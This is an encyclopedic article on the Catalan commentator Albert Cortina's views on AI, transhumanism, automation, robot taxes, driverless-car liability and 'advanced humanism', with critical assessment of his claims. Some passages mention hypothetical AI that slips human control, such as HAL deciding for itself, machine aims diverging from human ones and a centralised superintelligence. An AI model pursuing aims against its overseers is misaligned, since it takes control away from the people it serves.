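# Albert Cortina on artificial intelligence and society: his Spanish and Catalan commentary since 2016

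## Who Albert Cortina is and where he stood on AI by 2016

Albert Cortina Ramos (Barcelona, 1961) is a lawyer and urban planner who became known in Spain as a critic of transhumanism, the movement to take human beings beyond their present physical and mental limits through technology. In articles, interviews and lectures in Spanish and Catalan, he has commented on artificial intelligence (AI), automation and their effects on work, cities, human identity and political power. The Valencian philosopher Adela Cortina, who also writes on the ethics of AI, is a different person. Albert Cortina does not build AI systems, and he takes his account of the technology largely from other people, above all the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil. His own contribution is to ask, as a planner and a religious believer, who decides how people use AI and what in human nature ought to stay as it is.

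### From planning law to emerging technologies

Before 2013, Cortina worked on land and cities. He directed Estudi DTUM, a practice in Sant Cugat del Vallès, near Barcelona, that had specialised in planning, the environment and landscape since 1992. He advised governments and private clients, mediated in local planning processes, published on landscape management and landscape ethics, and taught applied ethics at two Barcelona universities. His planning work also led him to smart cities, which use sensors and data to run energy and urban services.

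Cortina changed his subject in June 2013, at an international workshop on human enhancement (the use of technology to raise the capacities of healthy people) in the Cistercian monastery of Poblet. The prior, Lluc Torcal, is a philosopher, theologian and quantum physicist. Cortina later explained the change in a planner's terms, saying that anyone who wants a city for people has to study what is going to happen to the people. Calzada and Busquets report this in *Resum del sopar-tertúlia* (2016), their account of a dinner talk he gave in Girona.

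Miquel-Àngel Serra, a biologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, also attended the workshop. Cortina told an interviewer for La Vanguardia's *Albert Cortina* (2015) that he and Serra decided that September to open a debate in a large newspaper. La Vanguardia printed an article by each of them on 29 September 2013 in its "Temas de debate" section. Ruiz's *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología* (2015) notes that the section carries two experts' answers on one subject.

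Cortina opened his article by retelling Kurzweil's forecasts with little comment, then discussed transhumanism and smart cities. He ended with his own view, that conscience, moral principles and an "advanced and just" democracy should set absolute limits on the new technologies so that a few enhanced beings could not rule everyone else. Serra said more bluntly that enhancement put the species at risk, and he asked whether it would be fair for a few people, probably the richest, to have it while the majority went without.

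Readers replied on the newspaper's website, at first briefly and then at length. After twelve months the two men had 223 texts by 213 people. Salvador Simó Algado, an occupational therapist at the University of Vic, feared that the owners of capital would push the project through undemocratically. The geographer Jaume Busquets Fàbregas objected to Cortina's hopeful claim that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution. He answered that hatred and selfishness are also part of our natural design. This is a strong objection to much of what Cortina later proposed, because a society's collective judgement is no better than the people who form it.

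*¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (Cortina and Serra, 2015) reprinted the two articles and the whole debate, and added a list of open questions for the reader. The contributors included engineers, monks, theologians and at least one prominent transhumanist, José Cordeiro. A reviewer in the journal Scripta Theologica (*Reseñas*, 2016) pointed out that they came from an educated section of the population, so they were not a representative sample of Spanish opinion. The royalties went to a Catalan foundation for people with intellectual disabilities, on whose board Cortina had sat until 2014. In *Humanidad Infinita*, Cortina and Serra (2016) collected the papers from a summer course they had directed in Santander. Their third book, *Singulares*, on emerging technologies and people with disabilities, came out late that year.

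### The terms he uses

NBIC technologies are the converging fields of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology. Kurzweil expects them, together with AI, to bring about the technological singularity, by which Cortina means the moment when artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Human and machine intelligence would then merge, with social effects that nobody could predict beforehand. A posthuman is a wholly or partly technological being whose capacities would far exceed human ones. Cortina distinguishes it from the transhuman, a person in transition who has some capacities above the normal range.

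In *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, his paper for the Santander course, Cortina (2015) grouped the transhumanist programme under three promises: superintelligence by merging with AI, superlongevity by defeating ageing, and superwellbeing by abolishing suffering.

He took two more terms from *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical. The technocratic paradigm is the Pope's name for the belief that technology will solve every problem. Integral ecology is his idea that caring for nature, persons and society is one task. The Santander paper quotes the Pope's call to resist the technocratic paradigm, but in it Cortina still hoped for a "wise integration" of the new technologies with the wish to conserve human nature, provided that both sides respected human dignity and freedom.

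Cortina was vague about when the singularity would come. In March 2015 he cited Kurzweil as expecting it in five to twenty years. That November, *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), an El Mundo article whose reporter interviewed both Cortina and Serra, gave 2024 as Kurzweil's date. That year has passed without a singularity. The talk at the Girona dinner was of 2045 to 2050. Forecasts this far apart deserve little confidence, but Cortina's case for acting early does not depend on any of them, because he was asking for ethical agreement before the technology arrived, whenever that might be.

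### The warnings of 2015

In March 2015, the month the book came out, an interviewer for the local newspaper Diari de Sant Cugat (2015) asked Cortina about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could have devastating consequences. Cortina agreed that it was a serious problem "if there is no control". For him the question was whether machines could become conscious, and he gave the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that begins to make its own decisions. He wanted to prevent a single brain from directing everything.

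He returned to the question of machine consciousness in the Santander paper. He wrote that perhaps no computer would ever be conscious, but asked what would happen if an artificial intelligence's aims came to differ from ours. These are separate problems, though he tended to treat them as one. A machine can pursue an aim its makers did not intend without having an inner life, so doubting that machines will be conscious is no reason to worry less about their aims. Cortina used "strong" AI to mean AI that consciously makes its own decisions, unlike the weak AI already in use. In the epilogue to *Humanidad Infinita*, he and Serra called strong AI worrying for future generations even though it was still distant. They relied on Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish pioneer of AI research, for the view that it was distant. He doubted that the singularity would come but still favoured limits.

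Cortina used stronger language about inequality than about the machines. He told the Diari de Sant Cugat that if the technologies developed as their promoters announced, segregation between humans "could be brutal". He explained how that might happen in *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, an interview with the magazine Ethic (Peñas, 2015). He argued that disability is partly relative. A person who speaks one language among people who speak several is already at a disadvantage, but until now that person could catch up by studying. Once some people can have a chip implanted that supplies the languages, those without it fall behind without having changed at all. If only the rich can pay, the result is the world of the film *Elysium*, where an elite lives long and well and the majority serves it. Cortina thought there was still time to choose otherwise. His argument is sound within its limits, and it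 does not require a singularity, because any expensive enhancement that works well enough could have the same effect.

The control Cortina called for in 2015 did not mean slowing AI down. He told La Vanguardia that the spread of AI was unstoppable and exponential, and for that reason urged people to heed the scientists and entrepreneurs who were warning of its risks. In a radio interview reported in Valors' *Albert Cortina* (2015), he said that regulation need not limit progress. Society might, for instance, allow changes to a person's "chassis" but not to consciousness or intelligence, and he thought society as a whole should settle such matters, not a council of sages. He told El Mundo that enhancements in healthy people should be decided case by case, on principles of precaution and prudence. He was most confident in July, when he told Peñas that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, that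 his own outlook was "techno-optimist", and that humanity should not brake this stage of its evolution.

Cortina demanded rules but named no law, no authority to make them and no threshold at which a technology should stop. The closest he came to a usable test was his distinction between chassis and mind, but his own example of the language chip fits both categories, because it sits in the brain and adds to what a person knows.

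### The Girona talk of October 2016

On 4 October 2016 Cortina spoke at one of the Sopars de Girona, a series of dinners with an invited speaker. The record is a summary by the hosts, Enric Calzada and Lluís Busquets, who set out questions and answers between descriptions of the courses. They also issued it in Spanish, with small differences, as *Resumen de la cena-tertúlia* (2016). Neither version is a transcript, and the wording may be the hosts' own. But some answers follow Cortina's Santander paper almost phrase by phrase, so those ideas are certainly his, even if he did not express them that way at the dinner.

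He began by telling the company that he was not a transhumanist. His tone had cooled since the summer of 2015. In *Ètica global per un futur singular*, his synopsis of a lecture from the same year, Cortina applies the term "techno-optimist" to the transhumanists and no longer to himself.

Cortina's position moved most clearly on the speed of AI development. He cited the open letter published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories included Hawking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Cortina said they set out the benefits of AI and urged an assessment of its future impact and safety, which is not a call to slow down. He attributed that call to Hawking personally and contrasted it with the transhumanists' wish to reach the singularity as soon as possible. He came close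 to adopting it himself, saying that people were handing more and more activities to machines and that everything changes once the machines learn. Calzada and Busquets report that he concluded "we must limit ourselves" and immediately admitted that the moment might arrive anyway.

He gave two reasons for this doubt. The first was that Eastern ethics differs from Western ethics in its values and view of the human being, so artificial intelligences may still appear in China or India however much "we" slow down. The second was that people have always gone beyond the limits they set, though he gave no example. Serra's 2013 article had mentioned one limit that bioethics codes imposed at the time, a ban on altering the genes a person passes on to descendants, but such codes restrain only those who accept them.

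The first reason also creates a difficulty for a proposal Cortina made in the same conversation, a "global ethics" to keep the new technologies in the service of persons and the biosphere. If values in Asia and the West are as far apart as he said, a global ethics faces the same obstacle as a global slowdown. He did not reconcile the two claims. In October 2016 he therefore thought that restraint was right but would probably not hold.

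His political answer to this uncertainty was what he called democratic noocracy. "Noocracy" comes from the Greek *nous*, mind, and he defined it as government by the wise, or by an intelligence in which human consciousness acts in concert. He had already used the idea in a 2013 article, which asked whether the future would bring a democratic noocracy, with collective intelligence and power spread horizontally, or a "cybernetic totalitarianism" that grows out of the internet. He also warned of noocracy without democracy. He told La Vanguardia in 2015 that a noocracy might replace democracy, and in the lecture synopsis he wrote of an undemocratic noocracy in which an elite rules the world.

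In Girona, a guest asked Cortina whether Google, Amazon and Apple were spies in the home. He replied by asking what sort of democracy we have if someone watches everything. He could imagine a new world order in which citizens, by choice or compulsion, connected their minds to an artificial superintelligence built like a beehive. Each citizen would do a set task, and the queen bee would be a centralised technological organism controlled by a biotechnologically enhanced elite. To prevent this, he said, people must start now to build a strong, critical collective intelligence that does not depend on any such centre.

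Both futures join many minds together, but they differ in who holds power and in whether members can still dissent. His proposal relies on the word "critical" to guarantee dissent. He did not say what institutions would protect it, and the summary does not cover elections, courts or the ownership of the machines. "Government by the wise" also fits awkwardly with his remark a year earlier that a council of sages should not decide. The beehive is a precise description of what he feared and combines his two worries of 2015, the single directing brain and the enhanced minority, but his alternative was still mostly undefined.

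He also associated the danger with more than one political camp. He said the technocratic paradigm arose in the neoliberal surroundings of Silicon Valley and might end up in the hands of collectivist ideologies. In the Spanish version, Calzada and Busquets add "China" in brackets. Podemos, on the left, was the only Spanish party he knew to have taken up the subject, in small discussion groups, and he suggested that it was perhaps beginning to move towards democratic noocracy.

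## Jobs, robots and cities: what he said in 2016 and 2017

Cortina could not say when superintelligence would arrive, but on jobs he gave a figure and a deadline, which has now nearly passed. He spoke about work, driverless vehicles and cities several times between January 2016 and April 2017. His fullest statement on the economy is *No sabemos qué es el bien común* (Zanón, 2017), a one-page interview printed on 4 April 2017 in the Catalan section of the business daily Expansión. The interview quotes his answers directly and includes a box summarising his views on taxes and consumption. The box is mostly in Zanón's words, so it is weaker evidence of what Cortina thought than his answers.

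### Two forecasts about jobs

While explaining superintelligence at the Girona dinner of October 2016, Cortina cited "rigorous studies" predicting that machines would do 40 to 50% of jobs in the United States within ten years, Calzada and Busquets report. Six months later he told Zanón that 50% of "non-routine" jobs might disappear in a decade.

The percentages are close, but the claims differ. The Girona figure is a forecast of how much of all work in one country machines will do. The economy can create new jobs as machines take over old ones, so this forecast does not by itself imply mass unemployment. In Expansión he named no country, spoke of jobs disappearing and limited the loss to non-routine work. Economists call work routine when it follows rules that someone could write down beforehand, as in bookkeeping or on an assembly line. Nursing, repairing an unfamiliar fault and designing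 a building are non-routine. In 2017 most researchers expected machines to take routine jobs first. Cortina had said much the same in Girona, where he expected creative, strategic and imaginative abilities to be less affected.

The word "non-routine" may therefore be a slip by Cortina or the newspaper. However, according to the box in the same interview, he favoured a tax on robots that replace the "most creative" jobs, which reverses the Girona view in the same way. Either Zanón misunderstood him or he had changed his mind over the winter.

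Cortina did not name a study, but his most likely source is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. A statistical model trained on those judgements then scored 702 occupations by the abilities each one requires. Frey and Osborne also regarded creative and social tasks as hard to automate. The country, the number and the exception for creativity match what Cortina said in Girona, though he may have got the figure secondhand.

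If this was his source, he overstated it. Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, but did not predict how many would be lost. A machine may be capable of a job for years before it costs less than the worker or before customers accept it. By the time of the dinner, economists writing for the OECD had also published a much lower estimate. In 2016 they looked at the separate tasks within each job and found that, on average across 21 countries, 9% of jobs were highly automatable. The labour lawyer Mercader Uguina, in *El impacto de la robótica y el futuro del trabajo*, expects robots to have a very large impact but says there is no consensus on how they will affect employment. Cortina's listeners could not have known from the phrase "rigorous studies" that researchers disagreed.

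The ten years of the Girona forecast ended in October 2026, and the Expansión decade ends in April 2027. US payrolls grew from about 145 million jobs in autumn 2016 to more than 155 million in 2025, and nothing close to a halving has happened since. The Expansión claim has failed as a forecast of job losses. The Girona claim is harder to judge because the Catalan word in the summary, *feines*, can mean tasks as well as jobs. He was wrong if he meant jobs. Machines certainly do more tasks than in 2016, but there is no agreed way to count their share, which makes the claim hard to test if he meant tasks.

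He did better, perhaps by accident, at predicting which kind of work was at risk. The AI systems that have advanced most since 2016 write text, make pictures and program computers, which are non-routine tasks. The odd wording in Expansión therefore fits the present better than the conventional view he gave in Girona.

Zanón objected that this was speculation. Cortina agreed, but said that these were trends and that the pieces were falling into place. A trend does not support a ten-year deadline, since it can take thirty years as easily as ten. Cortina also cited Japan, where he said robots were already taking jobs, even in services. But Japan's unemployment rate was then about 3% and its employers were short of workers, so it is better evidence that a country can have both many robots and nearly full employment. Cortina returned to automation, and to platform work, in 2024.

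### The sausage machine and the robot tax

Much of Cortina's concern about jobs was about public money. In Girona he asked the company to imagine a machine that does the work of six sausage-makers. He asked what resources its work would leave us and what we would do with the people whose tasks can be automated. Six employees pay income tax, and they and their employer pay social security contributions. When the machine replaces them, these payments stop and the six may need unemployment benefit, although the factory makes as many sausages as before.

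The money that used to go on wages becomes profit for the factory, income for the machine's manufacturer or a lower price for the customer, and the state can tax the profit and the income. Cortina's argument therefore depends on the state taxing them more lightly than wages. Spain did so in 2016, when social security contributions came to more than a third of an ordinary gross wage, before any income tax, while the general rate on company profits was 25%.

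He had come across the same worry in a draft resolution on robotics from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The day after the Girona dinner, he presented the draft to an association of family businesses at Barcelona's Chamber of Commerce. His slides for the talk, *Futuro singular* (Cortina, 2016), reproduced the committee's warning that robots might take over much of the work people now do. The committee said this would put the viability of social security in question if the tax base stayed the same, and could also make wealth and power more unequal.

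In Girona in October, Cortina said only that "some forum" had raised the possibility of making robots' owners pay social security contributions. In Expansión in April, he favoured taxing robots that replace workers to maintain the welfare state, because he could not imagine where else the money would come from. He gave no rate and did not define a robot. Robots are hard to define for this purpose, since spreadsheets and cash machines also replaced workers, and a tax on robots alone would give firms a reason to automate with software instead.

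Economists mainly object that a robot tax discourages firms from investing in machines, which slows productivity growth and leaves less wealth to share out. In an undergraduate dissertation on using the tax to fund a universal basic income, Ruiz-Socolado Parra also finds it plausible that taxes on capital could not raise enough money. He considers indirect taxes, such as VAT, more efficient, but admits that they would undermine the public sector's role in redistribution. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a tax on spending weighs more heavily on them.

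The most efficient tax may be the wrong one if the purpose is to protect people who lose from automation. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a robot tax makes sense while some workers in routine jobs can no longer change occupation. Once those workers retire, the best rate is zero. This supports temporary help for one generation, whereas Cortina wanted a lasting source of revenue for the welfare state.

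### Basic income, schooling and consumption

Cortina told Zanón that a minimum basic income would be necessary to calm the revolution that such large job losses would set off. He was arguing from public order and did not say that people had a right to the money. He gave no amount, but €600 a month for each of Spain's roughly 38 million adults would have cost about €270 billion a year, around a quarter of the country's output in 2016.

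Cortina may not have been recommending a basic income. Earlier in the interview he had described a world he feared, in which a dominant group keeps the benefits of technology and other people are "not necessary for work" and only spend. Straight after mentioning the basic income, he predicted that electronic money would replace cash in a "controlled" system, and that virtual entertainment would occupy a society unable to find meaning in life. A population without work that lives on a basic income is close to the world he feared, so he may have been describing how a government would keep people quiet. If he did want the payment, he needed to explain what people would do with their time, and he did not do so in the interview.

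His proposal for education was clearer. In Girona he called for an urgent change in schooling to develop what he called people's multiple intelligences, along with their creative, strategic and imaginative side. Even if his forecast was right, this reform would have come too late for nearly everyone it concerned, because a child who started primary school at six in 2016 was only sixteen when the ten years ended. His advice also assumed that creative work was relatively safe, which is much less clear now that AI systems do some of it.

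The last remedy was to consume less. Cortina supported what he called "materialist degrowth", which would not mean losing rights or giving up economic development. He said people could no longer have "five televisions and twenty cars". He thought consumption was already shifting from owning things to using them, and compared travelling in one's own car with taking a taxi or a suburban train. His position is milder than that of the degrowth movement, whose supporters reject perpetual economic growth. Buying fewer goods would also make the welfare state harder to fund, because it would reduce revenue from VAT, one of the indirect taxes that Ruiz-Socolado Parra prefers to a tax on robots. Cortina did not discuss how his remedies would affect one another.

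### Who answers for a driverless vehicle

Cortina is a lawyer, and his questions about automation were more precise when they concerned liability. In Girona he began with driverless metros, which Barcelona had had since 2009. Operators write long protocols for accidents on these lines. In the Catalan summary he speaks of "thousands of pages", but in the Spanish version Calzada and Busquets give "tens of pages", so the number is unreliable. He argued that even with these protocols, someone has to decide whether the manufacturer, the controller or the supplier is responsible, and he said driverless cars raise the same question.

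Liability is harder to settle for driverless cars than for a driverless metro. A metro runs on a closed track under one operator, who can compensate an injured passenger and then claim the money back from whoever made the faulty part. Cars share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and thousands of other people's cars. In the slides he showed to the family businesses the next day, Cortina wrote that nobody had yet settled who is liable and that legislation would have to do so. He also wrote that autonomous driving would need intelligent roads that communicate with the cars, and would therefore take time and huge public and private investment. He was mistaken about this, as driverless taxis now carry passengers on ordinary streets in several American cities, using their own sensors and maps.

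He also asked how people could put codes of values into machines that will have to make moral decisions, and said that brain implants would need even more care. In his slides he answered with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and on one slide he put "autonomous car" in brackets after "robot". Under the first law, a robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The laws don't help in the case that worried him, where a car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, because both choices break the first law. On another slide he asked whether driverless cars would drastically reduce accidents. That question probably matters more, because if they would, people will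 die in avoidable accidents while we wait for a solution to the rare dilemma.

### Electronic persons

Cortina told the Girona company that the draft resolution classed autonomous robots as "electronic persons", which overstated the proposal. The committee wanted the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to examine several legal solutions, including a special status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots so that they could be responsible for damage they cause. Cortina's slides gave a fuller account of the draft, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a European agency for robotics and AI. He also listed a code of conduct for robotics engineers, licences for designers and users, and separate rules for autonomous vehicles, care robots, medical robots and drones.

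He then asked whether a machine can make a moral decision, and discussed human, posthuman and animal rights together. The proposal did not depend on these issues, because the committee had in mind a legal status for robots similar to that of a limited company. A company has no conscience, but the law treats it as a person so that it can own property, make contracts and pay its debts.

By April 2017 he had reached the practical difficulty. In the box, Zanón notes that Parliament was considering the status for some machines, although it was not at all clear who would have to pay for them. A robot owns nothing, so a victim who wins a case against it receives nothing unless a person or company has set money aside for it. In that case, the law could simply make that person or company liable.

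Parliament had already adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. It kept the request that the Commission consider electronic personality as a long-term option, but left out two passages of the draft on subjects that Cortina raised in Expansión seven weeks later. One was a suggestion that companies might have to report how much robots contribute to their results, for tax and social security purposes. The other was a call for member states to seriously consider a general basic income. In the interview he favoured a robot tax and said that a basic income would be needed to prevent unrest, but he does not mention the vote in the printed text.

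The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The main EU law is now the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026; the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect even if the victim cannot show negligence, and a court may presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker of a faulty component can also be liable. The duties of owners, drivers and operators remain largely a matter for national law. The law therefore partly answers Cortina's question about the manufacturer, the controller and the supplier,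 and in every case a human being or an organisation pays.

### Cities

Cities were the subject Cortina knew best, but his statements about them are the least definite. On 28 January 2016, he gave a lecture at the Catalan architects' association (COAC) and took part in a debate on the singularity and urban ecology, according to the association's programme, *Singularitat tecnològica i ecologia urbana* (2016). COAC's Spanish announcement, *Singularidad tecnológica y ecología urbana*, lists among the other debaters Salvador Rueda, the ecologist behind Barcelona's superblocks, which are groups of street blocks that keep through traffic out.

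In his synopsis of the lecture, Cortina expected the internet of things, the network of everyday objects with sensors and connections, to give cities an "ambient intelligence". Objects would understand people's requests and help them find information. Planners could manage the city better, save energy and improve services, and residents would have more say over their surroundings. He regarded smart cities as an early stage of this process. But he added that an urbanism for people would require society's ethical values to develop along with its technology.

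The hope for more democracy is the weakest part of the argument. Sensors give information to whoever runs them, and better information at the town hall does not give residents a vote on how to use it. Cortina raised a version of this objection in Girona, when he worried about surveillance in a democracy.

At the same dinner a guest mentioned his project Hàbitats (+) Humans, "more human habitats". Cortina said he wanted an "ecological and social urbanism" to make cities and territories more human and inclusive, and to help all their inhabitants develop their abilities. This was part of his wider aim to increase human capacities without abandoning the human condition. He did not describe a pilot neighbourhood or a way to tell whether a city had become more human. With Rueda's superblocks, by contrast, residents can count the cars and measure the noise before and after.

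The project appears again in Cortina's slides for a lecture on 24 October 2016, which opened the academic year at CETT-UB, a tourism and hospitality campus in Barcelona. *Turismo inteligente* (Cortina, 2016) puts smart cities beside "cities in transition". It describes the degrowth movement and the more practical transition movement, whose members prepare for scarce oil and climate change by making communities resilient and bringing production closer to home. A slide with the words "the Earth is wounded" comes just before one on whether technology will save us. Later he contrasted the Pope's two paradigms in two lists and placed "smart" environmental efficiency under the technocratic one. In January he had presented the smart city as the beginning of something good, but by October he associated its central aim with the outlook he opposed, although he still asked whether the two paradigms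 might be integrated.

On another slide in the lecture, he suggested that AI could improve security systems by removing their weakest part, human management, and asked whether people would accept its advice. On several others, he recommended smart tourist destinations, with advanced digital infrastructure and QR codes for visitors, partly because they make a place more competitive. He said these destinations should also be sustainable and improve residents' lives. But a city that competes for more visitors will have trouble keeping to the biophysical limits he had just described, and he did not say in the slides which aim should come first.

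The debate that Cortina and Serra started reached scholars of the smart city. In *Smart City vs. Wise City*, Molpeceres Arnáiz used their 2015 book as evidence of how citizens saw Barcelona, alongside the opposing ideas of "smart" held by the mayors Xavier Trias and Ada Colau. She took the contrast between a smart and a wise city from two other contributors to the book, Nuria Chinchilla and Maruja Moragas.

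Cortina seems to have given no later lecture on smart cities, or at least none that can be found online. The introduction to *Transhumanismo* (2018), an interview with him in Hogar de la Madre's Catholic magazine, says that after more than 25 years in planning and nature conservation he was now working to preserve the human condition against transhumanism.

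## Advanced humanism: his answer on human identity, 2017 to 2020

Cortina wanted to preserve the human condition, and he set out what he thought it was in *Humanismo avanzado para una sociedad biotecnológica* ("Advanced Humanism for a Biotechnological Society", 2017). In an interview with the daily El Correo Gallego, Constenla's *Queda lejos el mundo feliz de la inmortalidad cibernética* (2018), he defined advanced humanism as a reworking of humanism in which biotechnologies serve people and the biosphere, while ethics, the humanities and spirituality lead scientific progress.

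Díez Bosch (2017) summarised the book for the Catholic news site Aleteia in *Humanismo avanzado, la propuesta para contrarrestar el posthumanismo*. Cortina thought humanity was about to take charge of its own evolution, so that "what we will be" was at stake. According to the blurb on the bookseller Libreria Coletti's website, humans would soon share their cities with mutants, cyborgs and robots with legal personality. Díez Bosch reports that Cortina accepted enhancement within limits and adapted a line of St Paul's, that everything is permitted but not everything is good for us. He had called himself a techno-optimist in 2015 but now preferred "human-optimist".

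### The argument about intelligence

In 2018 Cortina made the same argument to Constenla and, at greater length, to Hogar de la Madre:

1. Transhumanists reduce the person to calculating intelligence.
2. A person is more than that.
3. People must therefore develop their spiritual intelligence if human intelligence is to keep its primacy over AI.

Cortina's charge that transhumanists reduce the human being is only partly fair. He told Hogar de la Madre that they see a human being as simply a brain, without emotion or spirit, and cited as evidence the shift in scientific interest from the genome to the connectome, the map of the brain's nerve connections. But a neurologist can map the brain without believing that a person is nothing else. Cortina's own descriptions of the movement also count against the charge. The promise of superwellbeing, for instance, concerns suffering rather than calculation.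 In *Transhumanisme vs. Humanisme avançat. Iniciativa 2045 o Agenda 2030?* (Quadern de les Idees, 2019), he wrote that transhumanists hope to strengthen sympathy, altruism and love for all living beings. There he also called the movement a new gnosticism, after the ancient sects that wanted to free the spirit from the body. This is a different criticism, and it is a much better fit for people who hope to leave their bodies behind.

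A secular reader can still reject the idea that intelligence is only calculation. Marco Schorlemmer, a researcher at the Spanish research council's AI institute, did so a month later in the same Catalan review, in *La distracció d'una intel·ligència artificial sobrehumana* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had replaced intelligence with rational action, which means choosing whatever best achieves a given goal. This works well for chess or logistics, but he thought it dangerous to reorganise human life around that model. He also criticised transhumanists for valuing intelligence by its performance in the labour market. His argument, which does not depend on the existence of a soul, draws on cognitive science, which shows how the body and dealings with other people shape thought.

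Cortina's account of what else makes up a person has a secular part and a religious part. He told Constenla that people have three levels of intelligence: emotional, intellectual and spiritual. By spiritual intelligence he means the capacity for meaning and transcendence. He also reversed the transhumanists' symbol "H+", which stands for a being that is more than human, into "+H", which stands for people who become more human. Many non-believers would agree with that aim. The physicist and biologist Ricard Solé, a contributor to the 2015 debate book, wrote that a world that gave education the importance it deserves would probably already be posthuman.

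But Cortina, speaking to a general newspaper, also told Constenla that a human being is an immortal soul incarnate in a body. He added to Hogar de la Madre that people have received their innermost being from God, in God's image, and have Jesus Christ as their model. Transcendence had been part of his case from the start. The introduction to the 2015 book by Cortina and Serra opens with the claim that human beings aspire to unite with the infinite and the eternal.

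The conclusion about primacy is the weakest part, because "primacy" is ambiguous. Its most plausible meaning is control, since people who know what they want from life may be less willing to let machines decide for them. A secular reader could accept this and speak of "judgement" instead of spiritual intelligence. But Cortina offered no evidence that people behave this way, and even a wise public needs laws against companies and governments that misuse AI. If primacy instead means doing tasks better, spiritual growth will not help anyone calculate faster than a computer. If it means having greater worth, the growth is unnecessary under Cortina's own religion, which holds that everyone has full dignity as God's creation, regardless of their spiritual intelligence.

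Other parts of the Hogar de la Madre interview will persuade fewer people. Cortina traced transhumanism to the Enlightenment's wish for independence from God. He also called "gender ideology" a door to transhumanism, using a critical term for the view that gender does not depend on biological sex. His argument about intelligence does not depend on either claim. He also said that some Swedish companies made staff have microchip implants, and compared this with the mark of the Beast in the Book of Revelation. At the Stockholm business centre Epicenter, the best-known Swedish case, people volunteered for the implants.

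### Strong AI in 2018

Constenla asked whether machines could surpass humans intellectually. Cortina answered that weak AI was already part of daily life but was not yet autonomous, so it could not consciously make its own decisions. He said that strong AI, which could, was "far" from development. In 2024 he returned to the timing of the singularity.

His answer linked autonomy to consciousness, but AI systems have become much more autonomous since 2018 without this showing that they are conscious. They now write software and work through long tasks, choosing many of the steps without asking a person. Because Cortina made consciousness the test of strong AI, gains in capability alone cannot prove him wrong.

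The same test makes his judgement difficult to confirm, for reasons Jurado González (2023) explains in *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*. Some philosophers hold that a complete account of what a brain or computer does would still not explain why any experience accompanies it. If they are right, nobody may be able to check from outside whether a machine is conscious. Others, including most neuroscientists according to Jurado González, expect ordinary research to explain consciousness eventually. Until it does, nobody can use Cortina's test to tell whether strong AI has arrived.

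Cortina did not rule out conscious machines. In a February 2020 article for the website Frontiere, which consists mostly of quotations from his 2015 book with Serra, he included two views without choosing between them. The Jesuit anthropologist Xavier Melloni asks whether neurons create consciousness or only receive it, and whether artificial brains might receive it too. The priest Lucio Adrián Ruiz says that only human beings can think, love and decide.

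### A declaration of human values

Cortina told both interviewers in 2018 that the world needed a universal declaration of human values, which would state a global ethics for problems that cross borders. He also wanted laws to prevent the unwanted effects of the new technologies. He told Hogar de la Madre that technology was not bad but needed limits, which nobody had yet set. According to the blurb of his book, this ethics draws on perennial wisdom, the religious and spiritual traditions, and humanist thought. He did not tell either interviewer which values the declaration would include or who would adopt it.

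The UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows why a declaration of values would be harder to write. States with opposed philosophies could vote for it because it lists rights without explaining where they come from. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's preparatory work, reported that people agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Brazil proposed saying that human beings are created in the image of God, but the final text leaves this out. Cortina had followed the 1948 model more closely in his 2016 lecture synopsis, where he based global ethics on human dignity, liberty, equality and fraternity, principles that a reader can accept without sharing his belief in the soul.

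The distance between Eastern and Western ethics, which he had stressed in Girona, was still an obstacle. He told Constenla that China would fully adopt transhumanism in the coming years, to improve the species more than the individual. He told Hogar de la Madre that Europeans do not know how Asian countries conceive of the human being. But he may have exaggerated the distance. His 2020 article quotes a Tibetan Buddhist monk, Thubten Wangchen, who says that people are born able to evolve spiritually through inner work, a view close to Cortina's own.

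Governments have since done part of what he wanted. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that begins with shared values such as human dignity. But the recommendation is not binding, so it cannot impose the limits he called for.

### Three questions and a formula

In his Catalan article of April 2019, Cortina compares two plans for the century. One is the 2045 Initiative of the Russian multimillionaire Dmitry Itskov, who hoped to move human personalities into robot bodies, then into swarms of nanorobots and finally into holograms. The other is the UN's 2030 Agenda, a set of goals on poverty, the environment and peace that world leaders adopted in 2015. The comparison is uneven because Itskov's project has far less support than an agreement between states. Under his timetable, surgeons would also have been able to transplant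 a human brain into an artificial body by 2025, which is still not possible.

Cortina's three questions to transhumanists are more useful because they also apply to less fanciful projects. He asked where the energy and materials for a biotechnological society would come from. A planner would ask this, and the question already applies to AI. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

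He then asked how transhumanists would correct the inequality between "technological castes" that evolve at different speeds. Their usual answer is that prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones. The philosopher Antonio Diéguez, of the University of Málaga, accepts that prices might fall in a November 2025 interview, Catalán's *Debemos estar abiertos a la posibilidad de mejoras humanas éticamente aceptables*, but says that an elite would meanwhile have turned its economic advantages into biological ones. This supports Cortina's concern, since people who are already cleverer and healthier can use the delay to extend their lead.

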